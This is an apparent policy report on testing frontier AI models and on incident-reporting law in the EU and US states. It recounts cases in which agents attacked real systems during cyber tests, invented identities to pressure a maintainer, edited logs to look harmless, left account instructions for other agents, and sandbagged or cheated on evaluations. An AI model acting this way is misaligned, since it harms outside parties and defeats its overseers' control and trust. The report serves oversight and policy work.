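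More frequent testing and a safety margin would both help. A developer that tests every six months should act once a model reaches about 15 hours, which is the 40-hour threshold divided by 2.7 to allow for six months of growth. A developer that tests yearly should act at under 6 hours, so it is already late if its model is at 12 hours.

This calculation concerns the length of software tasks, and danger doesn't rise in proportion to that length. A model that can handle tasks seven times as long may gain no dangerous capability, or it may suddenly be able to finish an attack that used to fail at the last step. UK AISI separately measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete autonomously, which is more relevant to harm, though its suite of tasks is narrow. It found that this length doubles every few months and that the doubling has sped up.

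Progress also comes in jumps, mainly when a developer trains a new model. Testing each model before release therefore addresses much of the problem, but it misses models that staff use for months before release and old models that become more capable when someone builds better tools around them.

Even specialists misjudge how fast AI capabilities are improving. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes software forecasts that looked much too conservative only a month later. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had reached more than half of that by March.

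### Why a low score can mislead

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an open-source agent, OpenClaw, that it had placed in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can infer this much can probably also tell when it is being tested.

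A model that recognises a test can skew the results in either direction. It might behave well because it is being watched, which would make it look safer than it is, or do something harmful because it takes the setting for a game. In an assessment of its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic (2026) recreated a situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about what the 30% figure implies for real-world behaviour.

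Assessments can also underestimate a model, either because testers fail to draw out an ability or because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Cheating can make a score too high. The institute found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers now have to read transcripts as well as count successes.

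Tests also become less informative as models improve. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. Once several models can do that, the simulation no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. METR has the same difficulty because, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges, most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less. Writing harder tasks is slow, and getting a human comparison means paying experts to spend several days on each one.

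Irregular, which tests models before release, usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. In the runs that Anthropic later investigated, a single attempt took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they can't read them all in the time left, and if the first batch shows that a prompt was confusing, they may not have time to run a second.

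Some models never go to outside testers because the developer doesn't plan to sell them, and others are used internally for weeks before outside testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced for new models, to be done before staff can use them widely as agents. Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored use by staff. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but that control should rest more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. That seems right for long-running agents, because a one-day review can't contain a week-long task. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers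 are still building a model.

### UK AISI's July test

Testing also caused harm, or nearly did. In less than three weeks of July and August 2026, public disclosures implicated models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI in unauthorised activity during cybersecurity tests. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, warns against treating these incidents as the same kind of escape. In some cases containment failed, while in others somebody had set up the test wrongly or left its limits unclear, so an organisation that fixes only its sandbox may still be exposed.

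UK AISI's incident happened while the institute was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It ran seven models through the ranges 122 times, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident did not involve an escape from a sandbox. The institute had deliberately allowed open internet access and turned off filters to measure the models' full ability.

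Agents acted against real people and organisations in ten runs. Nine of these were Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth of that model's total, and one was a GPT-5.6 Sol run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

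The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

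UK AISI attributes part of the behaviour to the design of its tests. Some prompts contained errors that left the agent with no apparent way to solve the task within the rules, and none told agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. When UK AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in October, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. Testing only whether the model could identify the attack as harmful would therefore have missed the problem.

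OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, only the week before. In *Control, ownership, perspective*, Martin suspects the institute mainly regrets not tightening its monitoring straight away. The institute says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision fast enough.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July and a fourth by September. In all four, the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The tests came from the same outside partner, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

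- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real. In most of Anthropic's replays from points in the same run, it carried on.
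- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

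People disagree about whether to blame the set-up or the models. Irregular says the fictional company name in its insider scenario turned out to match a little-known real domain. It argues that the case reveals little about any particular model because the site was so poorly secured that most frontier models could have broken into it. Attacks of this kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

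Anthropic initially took a similar view and described the cases as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after replaying the Mythos 5 run with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

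These experiments support Anthropic's later view, at least for Mythos 5. A sealed network would have been enough to prevent all four cases, but a faulty connection can't explain why the models responded differently to similar evidence. Anthropic also admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, partly because it had never tested models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

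### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs ran a propensity test to see how agents would misbehave when given an impossible task and told never to give up. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents searched for benchmark answers that did not exist on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They probed for hidden pages, tried a standard database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title.

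Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and returned to it twice. The firm also acknowledged that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

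A test can cause trouble even if it involves neither hacking nor an impossible task. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including a crude and unsuccessful attempt to bypass its filters. The requests closely match a public benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying, so Cable and colleagues infer that somebody was grading the agents on finding an obscure fact. They had no access to the agents' reasoning, but the close match makes this explanation likely.

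### What evaluators changed

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and changed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and they check that each task can be solved within the rules.

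Anthropic added tests modelled on the incidents, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. It also gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI said it would review how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run. Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation and plans to check fictional names against real domains before every run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time.

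In November the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advised testers to use credentials that expire quickly, rehearse emergency shutdowns and avoid relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators get consent from anyone whose systems a test may touch, monitor the test and report fully afterwards. Both sets of recommendations are voluntary. The Trajectory Labs case suggests that warnings spread slowly, because by October any evaluation firm could have read three months of reports about agents that left their tests.

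Tighter containment also makes the measurements less accurate. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that a scenario without it is less realistic. A model that fails in a sealed range might succeed with a public code library or a leaked password, so its score understates what it could do for a criminal. Selective controls, such as letting agents download only approved tools, recover some of that realism. To account for the remaining gap, developers would have to lower their thresholds by a further margin, added to the one for capability growth between tests.

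## What counts as a reportable incident

The public learned about the agents that strayed from their tests in 2026 because outside researchers, breached companies, government testers and developers voluntarily disclosed the incidents. Several jurisdictions already require developers to report incidents, so GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, treats this reliance on voluntary disclosure as a sign of gaps in the law. Developers only have to report events that meet a legal definition, and most of the definitions require serious harm.

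### Five sets of rules

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale.

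The act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns that phrase into deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the act.

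The American states use the term "critical safety incident". The definition is nearly identical in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly. It covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
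- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

All three states use the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as Illinois: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

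| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Near misses | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: "serious incident" | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No | No, only systems on the market |
| EU code of practice: "serious incident" | Developer that signed the code, to the AI Office and any relevant national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Only as background in a report on a serious incident | Yes under the code, but the act's own definitions leave room for doubt |
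| California, SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, though deception of the developer can count without any harm | Internal use yes; training only in part |
| New York, RAISE Act: "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | As in California | As in California |
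| Illinois, SB 315: "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | As in California | As in California |

In all three states, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police. Under the EU code, the first report may leave out the analysis of causes. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

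California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The Illinois act takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, lists incident reporting among the duties that start in 2028 in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the act applies that date to safety frameworks and audits, not to its section on incidents. Developers would be wise to assume they have to report from 2027.

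### Gaps in the wording

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) separates an incident, which causes actual harm, from a hazard, which is only potentially harmful. Near misses are hazards, so Article 73 doesn't apply to them. The EU code requires developers to include any related pattern of near misses when they report a serious incident, but near misses alone don't trigger a report under that commitment.

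Under the state laws, only the deception clause covers incidents that cause no harm, and it applies only when a model deceives its own developer. In the British institute's July test, an agent invented fake identities to put pressure on a software maintainer, but the clause doesn't cover deceiving a stranger. The developer must also conclude that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a difficult judgement to make about its own product within 72 hours.

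All three states' laws cover internal use, and their reporting forms must include a question about it. Whether they cover training is less certain, because a frontier model is defined as one that *was trained* with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model escapes its sandbox a quarter of the way through. The company is already a frontier developer, since the computing power it intends to use counts under the laws. But the model has been trained with only 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations, so it arguably isn't a frontier model yet.

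European rules have a similar problem. The code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 of the EU AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The code also sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks, which the act's list of harms doesn't mention. Where the two conflict, the act's definitions prevail, so a developer could argue that a break-in counts only if it seriously harmed property or breached a rule such as data protection law. The Commission could reply that a duty to report serious incidents with the most powerful models makes little sense if it starts only at release.

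The triage tool shows how several regimes can split the reporting for one product. Under Article 73, if an AI system is a medical device, its provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights, such as the tool ranking patients lower because of their ethnicity. The act leaves deaths and injuries to medical device law. That law is wider than the act in one respect, since its definition of an incident includes malfunctions, according to the Commission's draft guidance. So the regulator could learn of the infections without fever, but under rules written for medical equipment. Under the American state laws, the hospital's vendor has no duties because it isn't a frontier developer.

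Smaller frontier developers, those with revenue of $500 million or less, must report incidents in New York and Illinois. They face no fine under these acts for failing to report, because the penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers.

New York's legislature first passed a wider definition. It used the term "safety incident", which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The National Law Review lists other triggers, including the escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. A safety incident required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm itself didn't have to happen. An amendment that became law on 27 March 2026 replaced this definition with California's,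 according to LegiPlex (2026).

California's *Labor Code section 1107*, in the whistleblower part of the same law, defines "critical safety incident" somewhat more widely. Its definition includes cases where stolen model weights lead only to property damage, and it covers any foundation model, however much computing power went into it. This difference affects which employees the whistleblower rules protect, not what a company has to report.

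### Control incidents

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains definitions that don't depend on harm. The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They therefore apply to outside evaluators, whereas the state laws place duties only on developers.

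A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. These can be limits on the scope of the task or measures that ensure human oversight. The definition applies whether the agent was in development, under evaluation or in ordinary use, and whether or not anyone outside the organisation was affected. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

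The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage appointments. If a criminal breaks into the agent's account and copies patient records, the hospital has had a cybersecurity incident. If staff ask the agent to shorten the waiting list and it cancels appointments without authority, the hospital has had a control incident, although nobody has broken into anything. If the agent breaks into another hospital's system to find free slots, both kinds of incident have happened.

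Now suppose the criminal hides an instruction in an email, and the agent obeys it and sends out the records. The agencies don't treat this as a control incident, because "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. They count an action as instructed if it results from a planted prompt or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model.

The two kinds of event need different remedies, even though the agent does something its operator forbade in both. A hospital can respond to a planted instruction by filtering emails and tracking down the attacker, but neither would stop an agent that cancels appointments on its own. If the figures combined the two, a rise in reports might mean that models had become harder to control, or only that attacks had become more common. Existing cybersecurity rules also already deal with attackers. Hoefer (2026),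 in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a jailbreak and an agent that crosses a limit by itself can produce similar headlines, even though only the jailbreak involves someone trying to make the system misbehave.

The line is harder to draw when the instruction comes from another agent. In the British institute's July test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. Their operator hadn't directed this, and it is unclear whether a fellow agent counts as an "adversarial source". An investigator may need weeks to establish whether a planted prompt was involved, so the operator might not know at first how to classify the incident. Operators could reasonably report such an event as a possible control incident and reclassify it later.

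The definition also depends on the word "significant", for which the agencies have no scale yet. They list severity scores as future work and advise each organisation to set its own in the meantime.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says OpenAI's security evaluation didn't have enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. According to GovAI, California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

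The text of SB 53 supports the view that the break-in wasn't reportable. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but an attack counts as a catastrophe only if it does more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Loss of control has a much lower threshold, but someone must still die or suffer bodily injury. The deception clause could have applied only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois will apply the same tests from January, so an identical break-in in 2027 probably wouldn't be reportable there either.

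OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Article 73 doesn't apply, because a model on a security test isn't a high-risk system on the market. The code of practice fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks. A signatory has five days to report after learning that its model was involved. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI had a duty to send it, because a company may notify a regulator to be safe, especially in the weeks when the AI Office was gaining its enforcement powers.

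Under the October definitions, the break-in was a control incident for OpenAI, assuming that nobody had directed the agents to attack a real company. The agents were on a hacking exercise, but permission to attack a practice target implies a limit on attacking anything else. The break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have evidence of what the intruders did on its servers, but only OpenAI could explain how its agents got there.

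### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy wouldn't load, so the model used the actual form on the State Department's live website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the submissions to the government and made them public in October, Hoefer writes.

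The model caused none of the serious harms on the EU's list, didn't hurt anybody, and isn't reported to have deceived Anthropic, so none of the five sets of rules required a report.

Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident, and this seems right. Anthropic had set the task in a practice environment, which implied that the model should stay there, and the agencies give unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of a control incident. The model responded to a technical fault by repeatedly acting on a real government system. This matters more than the content of the 20 incomplete forms, which a sceptic could say aren't "significant".

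The case might even count as a cybersecurity incident, although nobody hacked anything. NIST's existing definition of the term, taken from a federal statute, includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies. If the State Department forbids automated or false applications on its site, the model probably violated such a policy. But most people wouldn't call that a breach, and reporting it as one would obscure the useful fact that an AI system had left its task.

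### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

The tip has the same legal status as the visa applications. It fits the definition of a control incident, provided that nobody had told the model to contact the police, but it triggered no duty in California because it isn't known to have injured anyone. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone during an arrest, Anthropic would have had to consider whether loss of control of a frontier model had caused bodily injury, even though the model's behaviour would have been exactly the same.

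If the same thing had happened in Europe, lawyers would also have asked about fundamental rights. A false tip that named a real person might breach EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. It is hard to predict whether such a breach would count as a reportable serious incident because, as DLA Piper notes, the act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

| Rules | Hugging Face | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
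|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| EU code of practice | Probably, within 5 days of learning of the model's involvement | No duty | No duty on the known facts |
| California, SB 53 | No duty, according to state officials | No duty | No duty |
| New York and Illinois, if their laws had been in force | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Federal definitions of October 2026 | Control incident and cybersecurity incident | Control incident | Control incident |

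The White House has made a broader demand than any of the statutes. In October its Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. That process still needs a deadline and a definition of an incident. Without the definition, a developer can't tell whether 20 incomplete visa forms count as one.

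### When the clock starts

Suppose that the false tip had been reportable, and that it was sent on 15 July and detected on 25 September, with the message to the police following on 5 October. The model's action would have gone unnoticed for 72 days, and the police would have waited another 10. The reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois would not have included those 72 days. California counts its 15 days from discovery, so Anthropic could have reported to the state as late as 10 October. New York and Illinois would have required a report by 28 September.

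The laws differ slightly on when the reporting period begins. In Illinois, it begins when a company learns facts that are enough to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, so the company can't gain time by delaying its decision on how to classify the event. New York allows 72 hours from learning such facts "or" from a determination that an incident has occurred, and a lawyer might argue that a company may use the later date. California's law uses the word "discovering", which leaves more room for dispute about how sure a developer has to be.

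Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after it learns of the incident. A company might read about a break-in on Monday and find out only on Friday that its own agent was responsible. Article 73 is stricter because its final deadline is counted from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident itself. The provider must report immediately once it has established a reasonably likely link between its system and the incident, and may send an incomplete report first.

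There are good reasons not to start a reporting deadline at the event itself, because nobody can report what they don't know about. But a deadline that starts with discovery gives careless companies more time than careful ones. A developer that never reads its agents' logs may never have to report an incident that it might have had to report within the week if it read them every day. The rules therefore also need to require companies to look for incidents. The EU code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to tell them about incidents. State laws require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but let them choose the method.

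Outsiders could also start the reporting period sooner if they could tell whose agent had contacted them. The Philadelphia police had no obvious way to know that the tip came from an AI system, let alone whose system it was. This is one reason GovAI recommends more reliable attribution of agents.

An earlier state deadline wouldn't have resolved the police's other complaint, because the state laws require developers to report an incident to the state but not to those affected. The exception is when there is an imminent danger to life and the affected body is the right authority to deal with it. Only the voluntary federal practices list coordination with affected parties as a separate step.

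### Wide and narrow definitions

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The main argument is that rare disasters usually have common causes. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. Someone who knew only about the visa case might blame a broken practice form, but the visa case, the false tip and the break-in at Hugging Face together suggest that agents fall back on the real internet when a test goes wrong.

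Suppose one in every 500 unauthorised actions by AI agents injures someone. After 100 such actions, the chance that nobody has been injured is (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. A regulator that requires reports only of injuries would probably have received none by then, while one that requires reports of all unauthorised actions would have 100 to learn from. The chance of at least one injury doesn't pass 50% until there have been about 350 unauthorised actions.

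Hoefer notes that more reports could also show which behaviours look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. With that evidence, a regulator could drop a burdensome precaution that achieves little, which it would hardly dare to do based on a few dramatic cases.

The first argument for a narrow definition is that a wide one could produce too many reports to sort. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If one in 100,000 met a wide definition, that company alone would file about 4,800 reports. At four hours per report, reading them would take about eleven people a full year. These rates are only illustrative, but a state office with a handful of staff could easily miss the one report that mattered. Developers would also have to sort the events, and the engineers who can recognise a serious one are often those who would fix it.

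Penalties are another reason for caution, because a company that faces a fine of up to $3 million needs a definition it can apply within 72 hours. "More than 50 people" is clear, but lawyers could argue for months about whether an action was "significant" or compromised an "implicit" policy. The federal agencies can use such phrases because their practices are voluntary. If legislators copied these phrases into a statute with fines, reporting would range from almost everything to very little, depending on how cautious each company was.

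Legislators in California also meant to keep their law narrow. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill took a "very light-touch" approach and was much narrower than the one the governor had vetoed the year before. Because the narrower duty became law, it has produced more information than the vetoed one. But New York's amendment suggests that a wide definition can also be removed after it has passed.

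A wide definition can discourage companies from looking for incidents. If every unauthorised action has to be reported, a developer that improves its monitoring will find more of them, report more and look worse than its rivals. Its reports may also help people who want to sue it, because they record what failed and when the company knew. These problems strongly support treating reports of minor events more leniently, but do little to justify not collecting them, since the failure behind an unrecorded near miss can injure someone the next time.

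Much of the disagreement goes away if the reporting duty has more than one level. Developers could report deaths, injuries and serious break-ins within days, as they do now under the EU code, and send control incidents and near misses in a regular table with a line for each type. The 20 visa applications would then take one line. The code already lets a developer combine similar serious incidents in one report, and the three states already require large developers to send summaries of internal risk assessments, usually every three months. Legislators would still have to define a near miss, but a mistake there would matter less if the penalty were for leaving out a whole category rather than for misjudging one event.

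### Open models and deployed agents

A wider list of reportable events would still miss much of the risk if only frontier developers had to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang find this more worrying than the incidents at the large companies. Such a worm can run without an account with a frontier developer, so no developer would be monitoring it when something went wrong.

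The computing threshold in the state laws measures how much computation was used to train a model, which is a poor guide to what someone has connected it to. A smaller model with a company's bank details and permission to act alone can do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions. By early 2026, hundreds of thousands of agent tools were circulating. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. In September, Meta released Muse, an agent system that soon had more than four million users. Matias and Zhang would base the duty to report on how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

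California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but thought that further laws might be needed if those companies' models came to pose a catastrophic risk. That was reasonable in 2025, when the most dangerous abilities were mostly confined to a few companies. The worm suggests that further laws are needed sooner than they may have expected. Even so, a duty on everyone who runs an agent would apply to many small businesses and hobbyists. Most of them have no safety staff, and many would never hear of the law.

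Open-weight models also make it unclear who can report an incident. The developer of a large enough model has a duty to report in all three states, but once people download the model and run it on their own machines, the developer can't see what it does and may never discover an incident. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that adapt and deploy models. They also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, because some actors otherwise have an incentive to avoid it.

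The existing rules contain parts of such a system. Members of the public can file reports in all three states, though officials have to review only those from developers. The EU code asks signatories to help users and downstream companies report incidents, either to the signatories themselves or to the authorities. The triage tool's vendor could then report a fault it had traced to the underlying model, and the model's developer might see that other customers had found the same one. Reports of deliberate misuse, such as a criminal running a worm, would have to come from the victims, who may not know that an AI system was involved.

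## How incident reports lead to investigation and repair

An incident report leads to repair only if people act on it. Suppose the hospital whose agent cancelled appointments to shorten the waiting list reports this to the agent's vendor. Somebody still has to stop the agent, save its records, work out what it did and why, tell the patients, change the system, check that the change works, and warn other companies with similar agents.

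The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover most of the investigation and repair work. Under them, a developer responding to an incident collects, retains and analyses evidence, and shuts down the unwanted activity. Before letting agents resume, it verifies and strengthens their containment. It also coordinates with affected parties, notifies the government and shares information publicly. All of these steps, including notifying the government, are voluntary unless another rule requires them, such as the reporting duties in California or the EU.

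Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate the serious incidents they report and take corrective action. A provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could interfere with a later study of the causes.

### Preserving the evidence

People often raise the first alert. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The US agencies therefore advise developers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders.

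Many reports will still go elsewhere. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A patient whose appointment disappeared would similarly ring the hospital, and the model's developer would learn of it only if the hospital and the vendor passed the complaint on.

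Investigators need both technical and organisational records. Technical records show the agent's instructions, its actions and any changes to its task or permissions. Organisational records show who approved the agent, what safeguards they thought it had and who could have stopped it. With only the technical records, for example, an investigator could see that the agent had permission to cancel appointments, but might never learn that a manager had given it that permission to save staff time.

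Good security can make evidence harder to keep. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, partly to prevent agents from coordinating with one another, but a developer that wipes each machine after a run also wipes any logs stored on it. The developer has to copy the logs first to somewhere the agent can't reach, because logs that an agent can change are weak evidence. In UK AISI's July test, an agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

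Logs also have to be kept until an incident is detected, which can take months. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in about seven months later by searching old transcripts. If it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have had little left to study.

Keeping an agent's logs for a long time is bad for privacy, especially in a hospital, where they contain patient records. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even in pseudonymised data. A developer could keep little by default and preserve everything once it suspects an incident, but this fails if it doesn't suspect one until seven months later. The problem is still open, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

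### Finding the cause

Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework for investigating agent incidents that covers three kinds of cause: system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools an agent could use, and cognitive errors such as misinterpreting a request. The hospital's agent may have taken "shorten the list" too literally. It may also have had a permission it didn't need, or training that rewarded finishing the task whatever the consequences. The hospital can quickly reword an instruction or remove a permission, but only the developer can retrain the model.

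Investigators can test these explanations by replaying the run with one thing changed. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and the results led it to revise its view of how much the set-up was to blame. Investigators need many replays, because an agent may act differently each time even when nothing has changed. They also need access to the same version of the model, so outside investigators depend on the developer's cooperation.

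Establishing the cause of an incident takes weeks, so in its draft form for high-risk systems the European Commission at first asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving the definitive causes for the final report. In its proposed form, the OECD, an intergovernmental body, asks for much more at the start, including whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The Commission's approach seems more realistic for an early report, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

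### Notice, repair and follow-up

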